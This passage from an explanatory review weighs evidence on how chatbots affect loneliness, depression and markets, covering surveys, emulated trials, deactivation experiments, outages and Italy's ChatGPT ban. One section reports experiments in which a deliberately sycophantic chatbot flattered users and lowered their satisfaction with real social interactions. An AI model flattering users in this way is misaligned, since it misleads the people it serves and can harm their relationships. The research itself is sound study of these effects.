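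Another problem is that some online survey participants may now get a chatbot to answer for them. This is especially harmful to research on beliefs, because chatbot answers tend to be accurate and similar to each other. Suppose people answer half of the factual questions correctly, and 10 percent of them start copying answers from a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time. Measured accuracy rises from 50 to 54 percent and the variety of answers probably falls, even though nobody's beliefs have changed. An analyst could easily mistake this for an effect of chatbots on what people think.

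Costello and colleagues began their surveys with a test to keep out automated programs, then had a language model flag written answers that were incoherent, careless or apparently written by AI. Such filters can miss good imitations of human answers. They may also remove real people who have picked up a chatbot's vocabulary, some of the people this research most needs to include. Multiple-choice answers contain no writing to examine. A more reliable check is to interview some panel members in person and see whether their answers are less accurate and more varied than those of similar people online.

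## Comparing users with non-users, and trials that give or remove access

A panel that follows the same people for years may show that heavy chatbot users become lonelier or more depressed than non-users. This would not establish that chatbots are the cause, because people choose how much to use them. To address this, researchers can compare users with otherwise similar non-users, or run a randomised trial in which chance decides who gets a chatbot or has to give one up.

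### How users differ before they start

For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025, of whom 10.3 percent used AI at least once a day. These daily users were richer, better educated and more often male than everyone else. Only 7 percent of them were 65 or older, compared with 22 percent of less frequent users. Depression is generally less common among people with high incomes but more common among the young, so simply comparing depression rates between the two groups can hide a real harm or suggest one that doesn't exist.

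Researchers can adjust for age and income because surveys ask about them. Loneliness and illness are harder to adjust for, since they can lead to chatbot use as well as result from it. Someone waiting months to see a therapist, for example, may talk to ChatGPT in the meantime. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions, but these people might well be unhappy even if they had never used one.

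Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year to test whether loneliness leads to chatbot use, chatbot use leads to loneliness, or both. They asked the same questions four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. People who felt emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who used them more felt more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people also turned to chatbots, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

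Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory, and nobody assigned these people to use a chatbot, so a bereavement in March, for example, could lead to both more chatbot use in April and more loneliness in August. Still, their results make it likely that at least part of the link between chatbot use and loneliness in ordinary surveys comes from lonely people turning to chatbots for company.

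### A survey that found a link with depression

Perlis and colleagues measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms over the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27, and doctors usually consider referring people who score 10 or more. After adjustment for age, gender, income and similar characteristics, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than people who never used it.

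Daily users also had 29 percent higher odds of scoring at least 10. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in risk between groups. About 26 percent of less frequent users scored at least 10, and 29 percent higher odds would raise that to about 31 percent, a relative risk of 1.2.

Some details do not fit a simple harmful effect. People who used AI several times a day had no more symptoms than those who used it once a day. The link was also clear between the ages of 25 and 64 but not among the youngest adults, who are especially likely to seek emotional support from chatbots. But personal use was associated with more symptoms while use for work or school was not, which would be expected if confiding in a chatbot caused harm or if depressed people confided in chatbots. The researchers say their results fit either explanation equally well.

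### Imitating a trial with survey data

The same team then used a method called *target trial emulation*, which applies the rules of a randomised trial to data that already exist. In Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, the data came from three waves of a national survey between June 2024 and January 2025. The method works roughly like this:

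1. Researchers describe the trial they would run if they could. Here, it would assign some adults to use AI at least several times a week and others to use it less, then compare their depression scores.
2. They find people in the data who could have joined that trial and sort them by their use at a fixed starting date. Of 19,099 adults, 2,862 (15.0 percent) were frequent users.
3. They give some people more weight than others, so that the two groups resemble each other at the start. This replaces random assignment.
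4. They follow both groups forward from the starting date and compare how their scores change.
5. They repeat the analysis with different definitions to see whether the answer depends on them.

The third step is the least obvious, so here is an invented example. Of 100 lonely people, 60 use AI frequently, compared with 20 of 100 people who are not lonely. Lonely people score 10 for depression and the others score 5, whether or not they use AI.

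| | Frequent users | Less frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely (score 10) | 60 | 40 |
| Not lonely (score 5) | 20 | 80 |
| Average score before weighting | 8.75 | 6.67 |
| Average score after weighting | 7.50 | 7.50 |

In this example, frequent users seem about 2 points more depressed, although AI has no effect on anyone. Researchers often correct for this by weighting each person by 1 divided by the probability that someone like them would be in their group. Each lonely frequent user counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.7 people, and each frequent user who is not lonely counts as 1/0.2, or 5. Both groups then represent 100 lonely people and 100 others, and the false difference disappears. That difference would have remained if the survey had not asked about loneliness.

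### What the emulated trial rules out

The change in depression scores was 0.18 points lower among frequent users than among other people, with a 95 percent interval from −0.94 to 0.59. A negative difference means frequent users did better, but the interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect.

If the weighting worked, the interval makes an average harm above 0.59 points unlikely. Scores in the 2025 survey had a standard deviation of 6.7, so 0.59 points is about 0.09 standard deviations. Both differences in that survey, 0.86 and 1.08 points, are larger than 0.59. HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression* quotes the researchers as saying that confounding may explain earlier findings of this kind.

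The two studies measured slightly different things, however. The survey compared daily users with people who never used AI, while the emulated trial compared frequent users with everyone else, including people who used AI once a week. The emulated trial also counted only changes after the starting date. If a chatbot had already made someone depressed by June 2024, that person would start with a high score, and the earlier harm would not count.

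Dropout is a bigger concern. Only 3,109 people, or 16.3 percent, returned for the follow-up. If frequent users who got worse were especially likely to drop out, the researchers would have missed the harm they were looking for. Random dropout would only make the estimate less precise, and if worsening depression raised dropout equally among frequent users and everyone else, much of the bias would cancel out. Weighting can correct for the bias only as far as earlier answers predict who will leave.

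An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. If AI raised the scores of 1 percent of frequent users by 10 points and didn't affect the rest, the average would rise by only 0.1. Perlis and colleagues used software to search for groups with unusually large or small effects and found no significant evidence of any. But if frequent users returned as often as others, the follow-up included only about 470 of them, and 1 percent of that is fewer than five people.

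Even so, the emulated trial is the better evidence on whether AI raises depression in most adults, because it measured use before the change in symptoms. It suggests that any average effect over a few months in 2024 was small, though this may not apply to the chatbots of 2026.

### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied people who may be at more risk than the average AI user. They found 3,451 members of a Reddit forum who had written phrases such as "my Replika" (Replika is a popular companion chatbot). They collected these people's posts from the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum.

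The researchers estimated each person's *propensity score*, the probability of being a Replika user given their earlier posting habits and language. They compared people with similar scores, which left 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups of roughly 6,000 each. One group had posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, another about voice assistants such as Alexa, and the third in forums about films and cute animals. The researchers then used difference-in-differences to remove any remaining stable differences between the groups.

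The share of Replika users' posts expressing loneliness rose by about half a percentage point relative to all three groups, and the share expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Replika users also wrote more about other people, which the researchers regard as a good sign.

For anxiety, the result depended on the comparison. Anxious language rose among Replika users relative to the general chatbot users and the film and animal fans, but not significantly relative to the voice assistant users. In a simpler comparison of matched people, Replika users used 20 percent less anxious language than voice assistant users.

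Difference-in-differences cannot remove the effect of an event that happens around the time of the first post. One of the 18 companion users the researchers interviewed had lost a partner and chose a chatbot character who resembled that partner. Grief like that could increase lonely language whatever effect the chatbot had. People who join a forum about AI companions also have a new place to write about being lonely, so their language could change more than their feelings. The software that labelled the posts was about 90 percent accurate in tests, so labelling errors could be large compared with changes of around 1 percentage point.

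The result justifies closer study of companion users. It is weak evidence that Replika made them lonelier or suicidal.

### Paying people to stop

A randomised trial avoids the problem that people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't. When most people already use one, researchers can ask some of them to stop, as economists have done with Facebook. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, run between May and July 2026.

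The participants were 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Of these, 306 were randomly assigned to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked the websites of common assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Everyone answered questionnaires before, during and after the two weeks, and short daily surveys in between.

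Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than for company. About 84 percent said that productivity was their most frequent purpose, and only 3.2 percent of the conversations that the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
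| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |

Emotional state and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly. The average increase in time spent socialising was also not significant, although the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks.

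Participants' accounts suggest how a work tool could affect loneliness. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. But only 7.7 percent of responses mentioned turning to people instead, while 42 percent described little or no change in social life and about 9 percent described worse or mixed social interactions.

The reduction in loneliness was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. This might mean that the effects of AI build up over years. But people chose when to open an account, so early users may differ from later ones in other ways.

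### How far to trust the deactivation trial

Random assignment makes the trial stronger evidence of cause than any of the comparisons above, but it has several weaknesses.

The researchers accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who depends on a chatbot for comfort might refuse, so the results may not apply to the people most attached to AI.

Self-reports in this trial may be biased because participants knew how long they had to abstain, and some may have expected to feel better or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Giving the comparison group one day without AI reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The follow-up also suggests that self-reports can be inaccurate. The 14-day group still reported using AI much less than the comparison group, but the usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference.

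In the 14-day group, 85.9 percent of participants completed the final survey, compared with 74.3 percent in the one-day group. Payment may explain the difference in dropout, since the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. If sociable people in the one-day group were too busy to finish, that group would look lonelier than it was, and the benefit of stopping would look too large. The researchers got similar estimates after adjusting for differences between people who finished and people who dropped out, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

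The trial was also designed to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect it found. Repeating the questionnaires made the estimate more precise than a single one would have, but the p-value of 0.028 still implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. Estimates that barely reach significance tend to be too large, so a second trial would probably find a smaller effect.

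OpenAI provided a grant that helped pay the participants. Zhao and colleagues report that they had chosen to study ChatGPT before receiving the grant and that OpenAI had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish. The main result is also unfavourable to OpenAI, so the funding is not a strong reason to doubt it.

About 19 percent of the people in the 14-day group who finished broke the rules at some point. This probably makes the estimate too small, because it mixes people who stopped with people who didn't.

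### Trials that give people a chatbot

The largest benefit comes from a chatbot designed to treat distress. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a trial with 1,964 Mexican women who had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. Half received free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines a chatbot trained in cognitive behavioural therapy with a mood diary and guided exercises. The other half waited six months for access.

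Over those six months, access improved mental health by about 0.3 standard deviations, which is within the usual range for psychotherapy. Severe symptoms became up to 27 percent less common. Women with the app were 35 percent more likely to have seen a psychotherapist in the previous month, so the app does not seem to have replaced human care. Mental health was again self-reported, and women who were given nothing may have felt disappointed, which could exaggerate the benefit.

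In the first week 82 percent of the women used the app, but by six months fewer than 10 percent did, and average total use was only about four hours. The benefit lasted anyway, perhaps because the women had learned habits such as a better sleep routine. Those who improved most were not the heaviest users. Daily time also made no difference in the deactivation trial, so hours of use may be a poor measure of how strongly a chatbot affects someone.

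*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a similar result for students who used a well-being app called Flourish. Their mood improved relative to a control group, and their loneliness fell faster over six weeks. The app encourages people to act in the real world, for instance by thanking someone.

General chatbots have produced smaller and less consistent effects. The four-week trial that accompanied the log study by Phang and colleagues assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's nine groups, which combined text or one of two voices with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. After adjustment for time spent using the chatbot, people who used a voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who used text, on a scale from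 1 to 4. Across all groups, people became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's friendliness affects its users. They adjusted the internal workings of an AI model to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to actively seeking a relationship. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

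Friendliness had no detectable effect on emotional health, with an estimate of 0.00 standard deviations and an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The narrow interval makes this null result more informative than most. But people who talked to the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to have an AI companion in future. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more came to like the chatbot less while missing it more, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence.

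The topic of conversation had a small effect too. Participants who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. The researchers also compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Those who discussed emotions did no worse than this third group, while those who discussed politics did better. The comparison with the third group was not randomised, but it suggests that people who discussed emotions missed a benefit more than they were harmed.

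*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments on flattery that JCOTS described. The longest experiment included 1,364 Americans. Some used no chatbot, and the rest discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks. Satisfaction with real social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The time people spent with others did not change.

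The researchers had chosen dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so flattery was more likely to do harm than in ordinary use. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, they tested one suspected way that sycophancy could damage relationships and found that a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more.

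### Why the results differ

Some of the variation comes from the product. Mindsurf and Flourish direct people towards sleep, exercise or friends, while a general chatbot mostly answers whatever the user asks. People's reasons for using the same type of product can also matter. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese students, found no link between how often they used AI and their symptoms of depression. Using it to search for information was associated with slightly fewer symptoms, and chatting with it for company with slightly more. But the students chose how to use it, so these uses may not have caused the differences.

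The trials also studied different kinds of users. The Mexican women were distressed and had little access to care, so they had more to gain than a typical ChatGPT user. The students in other trials had many potential friends nearby. Lonely pensioners might benefit more from a chatbot than either group.

A trial's result also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 new university students spent two weeks either talking to a supportive chatbot, texting another first-year student they didn't know, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting another student reduced loneliness. The chatbot improved students' mood but was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness. A researcher might have called the chatbot a failure if the only comparison had been texting another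 student, but harmless if it had been the journal.

| Trial | Main comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Angelucci and colleagues | Waiting six months for the app | The app against no extra help |
| UBC | A fellow student or a journal | The chatbot against a person or a small daily habit |
| Fang and colleagues | Other ways of using ChatGPT | One kind of use against another |
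| Kirk and colleagues | Colder versions of the same chatbot | Friendliness |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral chatbot | Flattery |
| Zhao and colleagues | One day without AI | A two-week break from established use |

This makes it unwise to average the trials into a single "effect of AI", and it means that findings that seem to conflict may be compatible. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that companion apps relieve loneliness about as well as interacting with another person, which seems to contradict the student trial. But a conversation can make someone feel better at the time without changing how lonely they are two weeks later.

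Chatbots may also help most when they lead people to talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it than people who used AI for something unrelated.

### When a small average effect matters

A change of 0.1 standard deviations is too small for most people to notice, but if it applies to everyone, it can substantially increase the number of people with extreme problems. Suppose that loneliness follows a *normal curve*, a symmetrical bell shape, and that the 2.3 percent of people who are more than two standard deviations above the average need help. If everyone's loneliness rises by 0.1 standard deviations, people who were between 1.9 and 2 standard deviations above the old average also cross that line, and the share who need help rises to 2.9 percent.

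If everyone's loneliness rose by 0.1 standard deviations, about 6,000 more people in a million would pass the threshold for needing help, set at two standard deviations above the original mean. The relative risk would be about 1.26. The proportional increase is larger further out, with the same shift raising the share beyond three standard deviations by 38 percent. Lowering everyone's loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations would reduce the share beyond two standard deviations from 2.3 to 1.8 percent.

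The calculation depends on the shift being the same for everyone. An average rise of 0.1 can come about in other ways, with very different results:

| Who changes | Share beyond two standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.3% |
| Everyone, by 0.1 | 2.9% |
| A random 5 percent of people, by 2 | 4.7% |
| Only people near the average, by too little to cross the line | 2.3% |

Trials rarely include enough people to tell these patterns apart. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of flattery were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, which is closer to the pattern in the second row. The feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues proposed would produce a pattern more like the third row, with vulnerable people changing most.

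A normal curve can describe depression scores poorly. In the 2025 survey by Perlis and colleagues, the average score was 6.4 and the standard deviation was 6.7. A normal curve with those figures would put about 17 percent of people below zero, which is impossible. Many people have few symptoms and a minority have many, so an analyst should count how many people cross a threshold in the actual data instead of estimating the number from a normal curve.

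The calculation also fails if only people's answers change. Someone who has just spent two weeks without ChatGPT may describe the same social life more cheerfully without being any less likely to end up in hospital. It fails too if the effect fades after a month, because such a brief change would not cause years of extra illness.

### Years of use, and friends who also use AI

People's questionnaire answers can change within two or three weeks, but few marriages end in that time. Even if all 306 people in the 14-day group had been married, the divorce rate in England and Wales would predict about 0.1 divorces among them in two weeks. The trials therefore have to measure possible early signs, such as loneliness, although it is unclear how well those signs predict later harm.

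Short trials also can't show whether an effect will grow or fade. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly chatbots were at first 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same period, but we can only guess whether either trend would continue for five years.

Longer studies have so far had to do without random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. But only 439 users, or 37 percent, answered the second survey, and life events during that year could have affected both their use and their well-being.

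A randomised trial lasting a year would be expensive. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference of d standard deviations with 80 percent probability takes about 16/d² people in each group, or 1,600 for a difference of 0.1. Paying 1,600 people $40 a week to avoid AI for a year would cost about $3.3 million. Many would probably give up, especially if their jobs required AI, and those who remained would not be typical users.

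More money would not solve the problem that other people's chatbot use also affects participants. Suppose colleagues in an office used to ask one another for help, but most now ask a chatbot instead. Even someone who never uses one has fewer conversations. If researchers then paid one employee to stop using AI and compared her with a colleague who continued, the trial would not detect that loss, because both would already have lost those conversations. The comparison group is affected too, just as people who lived near a state with legal betting were.

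The error can also go the other way. The employee who gives up AI may ask her colleagues for more help and feel less lonely, but they may resent the interruptions. A trial that surveys only her would record the drop in her loneliness and miss her colleagues' resentment.

To measure effects on whole groups, researchers would have to assign whole groups, for example by delaying a chatbot's introduction in some schools or offices. People in the same group resemble each other, so each one adds less information. The required number of people grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between groups. For classes of 30 and an r of 0.05, the factor is 2.45, so a trial that would need 3,200 people if they were assigned individually would need about 7,800 pupils in 260 classes. Pupils whose access was delayed would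 still have friends in other classes and chatbots on their phones at home. Outages and bans sometimes change access for a whole country at once, though not at random.

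## Outages, bans and product changes as natural experiments

An outage or a ban is a *natural experiment* if it is outside users' control and changes access to a chatbot for some people or at some times but not others. The two-week deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues included only people willing to stop using AI in exchange for money, while an outage also affects people who would have refused.

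Researchers still need a comparison group, which is hard to find for ChatGPT because it became available almost everywhere at once in November 2022. The exceptions included China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, which differ from other countries in too many ways to make good comparisons.

### What Facebook's launch made possible

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges over the next two and a half years before admitting the general public. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the launch dates with a national survey of students' health that was already running. They used difference-in-differences to compare colleges that had just received Facebook with colleges that did not yet have it. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived.

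Facebook reached selective colleges first, so students at early and late colleges may have differed from the start. This doesn't bias the estimate as long as their mental health would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

Student health surveys still exist, but chatbots did not launch at different times in similar places. Some universities bought campus-wide chatbot licences at different times, but their students could already use free versions, so a licence changes exposure much less than Facebook's arrival did. Researchers have therefore mostly studied moments when access stopped.

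### When ChatGPT fails during trading hours

Stock exchanges record every trade to a fraction of a second, so even a short outage can have a measurable effect. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023 and found that trading in American shares fell during them, especially in companies that had just released news. Two articles from the researchers' own university give different figures for the fall. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at about 10 percent of average volume, and Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts it at about 6 percent. According to Chong, trading did not fall until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders.

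Share prices also moved less during the outages. Cheng and colleagues think this is because fewer well-informed investors were trading, since trades based on real information tend to move prices. They also found that AI-assisted trading makes prices better reflect what companies are worth in the long run.

Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, came to a less favourable conclusion after studying retail investors, who trade with their own money, during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024. The study compares each outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days.

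| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

During chatbot outages, share prices moved together less, and three measures of disagreement between investors rose. The study's explanation is that investors who ask the same chatbot get similar answers, so their mistakes no longer cancel out and can together move the whole market.

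### Two readings of the same calm

Both studies found that prices were less volatile during outages, so the dispute is about the cause. Later prices can help settle it. If investors sell a share because they have learned something true, its price should stay lower, but if they have overreacted, it should recover.

Heavy retail selling was normally followed by a small fall in prices and then a recovery within three to five days. This pattern was weaker during outages, as the overreaction theory predicts, but the difference over several days was only marginally significant. By contrast, the paper's slides report that heavy retail buying was followed by significantly worse returns over the next three days during outages than at other times, which would make sense if ChatGPT normally helps people choose what to buy.

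Other details weaken the claim that ChatGPT makes investors act alike. The study measures disagreement by unusual trading volume, not by asking investors what they think. If investors were copying the same advice, their orders should have been more one-sided when ChatGPT was working, but the study found no significant difference. And although it has 1.56 million observations, the 27.5 percent figure depends on only 21 outages, because a market-wide movement affects every share at once.

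The timing of the outages appears unrelated to the stock market, which strengthens the study. OpenAI's reports gave a cause for 11 of them, such as a software bug or a power failure, and none of these causes involved the market. In a test that dated each outage one day earlier, retail trading did not fall significantly.

Both studies could be right about different investors or different years. Cheng and colleagues found that trading fell more among institutions than among retail investors. Cheng also told Lee that the benefit they found came when relatively few people traded with ChatGPT and might not last once everyone did. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* proposes a model in which wider use first makes markets more efficient and then less so, because traders' errors become more alike.

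The study by He lists several limits. It cannot show what investors asked ChatGPT or which of them used it, and it covers only shares that retail investors trade often. Some investors may have switched to a rival during an outage, which would make the estimates too small. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic (2026) use a design that could help with this last problem. According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, they distinguish outages of only one of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from simultaneous outages of several, when investors have fewer alternatives.

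### Why a short outage misses slow harm

An outage temporarily stops people from using a chatbot but barely reduces their total exposure to it. Someone who has used ChatGPT for an hour a day for two years has spent 730 hours with it. A two-hour outage at a random time removes about five minutes of use on average, or 0.01 percent of that total. If two years of use have damaged a marriage, the damage will be almost the same during the outage as before it.

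Some effects may continue after a person stops using conversational AI. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) describes an experiment in which 61 students did creative tasks for a week, with or without ChatGPT. The boost to creativity disappeared without ChatGPT, but the students' ideas remained similar to one another. An outage study would miss that lasting similarity, although it would detect the drop in creativity.

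Outages can also exaggerate the benefits of a chatbot. Suppose a worker would complete 100 tasks a month if chatbots had never existed. With one, she completes 105, but her skills have faded, so without it she now completes only 95. An outage would make the chatbot appear to add 10 tasks a month, when it really adds 5. The other 5 reflect her dependence on it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers who went without chatbots, is useful for studying this dependence because people often notice how much they rely on a tool only when it stops working.

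### Longer interruptions

Weeks or months without a chatbot could reveal more. Four changes since 2023 have clear dates:

| Event | Who lost access | What researchers have studied |
|---|---|---|
| Italy blocks ChatGPT, April 2023 | People in Italy, for about four weeks | Programming, share prices and financial forecasts |
| Replika removes erotic role play, February 2023 | Users worldwide; earlier customers could restore it from 24 March | Reddit posts |
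| OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, August 2025 and February 2026 | Most users in August; paying users soon got it back, until February | Social media posts |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | Users under 18 | Apparently no outcomes yet |

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have linked any of these events to medical, divorce or credit records.

### One Italian ban, three answers

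Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned in late April. Several teams compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere, using public records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code.

After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). The version that replaced it, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in those two days, while experienced programmers showed no systematic change overall. *Beyond Code* (2025) found an immediate fall of 8.7 percent.

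The 50 percent figure is the least reliable. It covers only finished software releases by people who had listed an employer or other organisation, and on a typical day just 2.4 percent of them released anything. It is also the only statistically significant result among the 16 estimates in the main table, which cover four measures, two groups and two periods. With 16 tests at the 5 percent level, about one false positive is likely.

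The later version covers more than 36,000 programmers instead of about 8,000 and leaves out the Easter holiday, which began on the first Friday of the ban. A plausible explanation for its surprising result for beginners is that the ChatGPT of 2023 often made coding mistakes that they struggled to spot. But it covers only four working days after the ban began, so it is weak evidence of what a month without ChatGPT would do.

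Many Italians also got around the ban. The 2023 version found more searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, and more use of Tor, an anonymous browsing network. Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available. People who kept their access dilute the measured effect. If the true fall in output were 10 percent and 40 percent of users evaded the ban, researchers would measure a fall of 6 percent. This calculation assumes that evading the ban takes no effort, but Kreitmeir and Raschky's first explanation for the fall in output they measured was that programmers had spent their time looking for a way around the ban.

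*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, uses a better comparison group. It compares Italian and foreign financial analysts who covered the same Italian company, so news about the company affected both. The Italians issued fewer forecasts during the ban. An earlier draft, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), also found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened, a sign that shares had become harder to trade. That gap narrowed during the American outages. Losing ChatGPT therefore seems to have had opposite effects on the two markets, which is a reason not to generalise from either.

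Italy banned ChatGPT only four months after its release, so even perfect records of Italians' mental health from April 2023 could not show the effects of years of use.

### Grief after an update

People who lose a companion chatbot may suffer more than programmers who lose a tool. The companion chatbot Replika removed erotic role play for users everywhere after Italy's data protection authority ordered its developer on 3 February 2023 to stop processing Italians' data.

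In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. To check for a seasonal pattern, they made the same comparison for 2022. The share of negative posts rose by 12 percentage points more in 2023 than in 2022.

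A later study by De Freitas and colleagues also covers the August 2025 switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent in the Replika forums and from 20 to 33 percent in the ChatGPT forums. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20 percent of the Replika posts and 15 percent of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

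These posts are good evidence that some people were distressed, but they cannot show how many. In the 2024 study, total posts rose from about 93 a day to about 374. Much of the change could come from unhappy users who had seldom posted before, while contented users kept quiet. Comparing the same people's posts before and after the update would help, but it would still miss anyone who never posts.

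Complaints also come disproportionately from people with emotional ties to the chatbot. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found emotional engagement in at least 30.5 percent of complaints about GPT-5 in the week after its release, although such use made up about 1.8 percent of ChatGPT use overall. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) also found practical complaints, from users who said the change had disrupted work routines they had built around GPT-4o.

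When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. These users were probably among the most attached to it, so their reactions would be a poor guide to everyone else's. It is also unclear what they lost. Many users called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) disputes that the models had become less empathetic.

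### Losing a companion and having had one

Distress after a chatbot disappears does not show that having it was good or bad. These invented scores show how one person's distress might change:

| Period | Distress score |
|---|---|
| Without ever having a companion | 10 |
| While using one | 12 |
| First month after losing it | 15 |
| One year after losing it | 10 |

Researchers who compared her last month of use with her first month without the companion would find that her distress rose from 12 to 15, and might conclude that the companion had been protecting her. If they waited a year to take the second measurement, they would find that her distress had fallen from 12 to 10 and would conclude that the companion had been harmful. Both measurements would be correct, because the companion raised her distress by 2 points for as long as she used it, and losing it temporarily raised her distress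 by 3 more.

Existing studies of updates mostly measure the short-term harm of losing a companion. Replika restored existing customers' old companions after seven weeks, so researchers could not observe the effects of a year without the feature. Yuan and colleagues compared new Replika users with similar Reddit users to study the effect of having a companion, but without random assignment.

The harm people suffer when they lose a chatbot matters in its own right. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, expect such losses to become more common as regulators demand protection for vulnerable users. A rule could help users over several years but make the first month difficult for them.

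### Age limits

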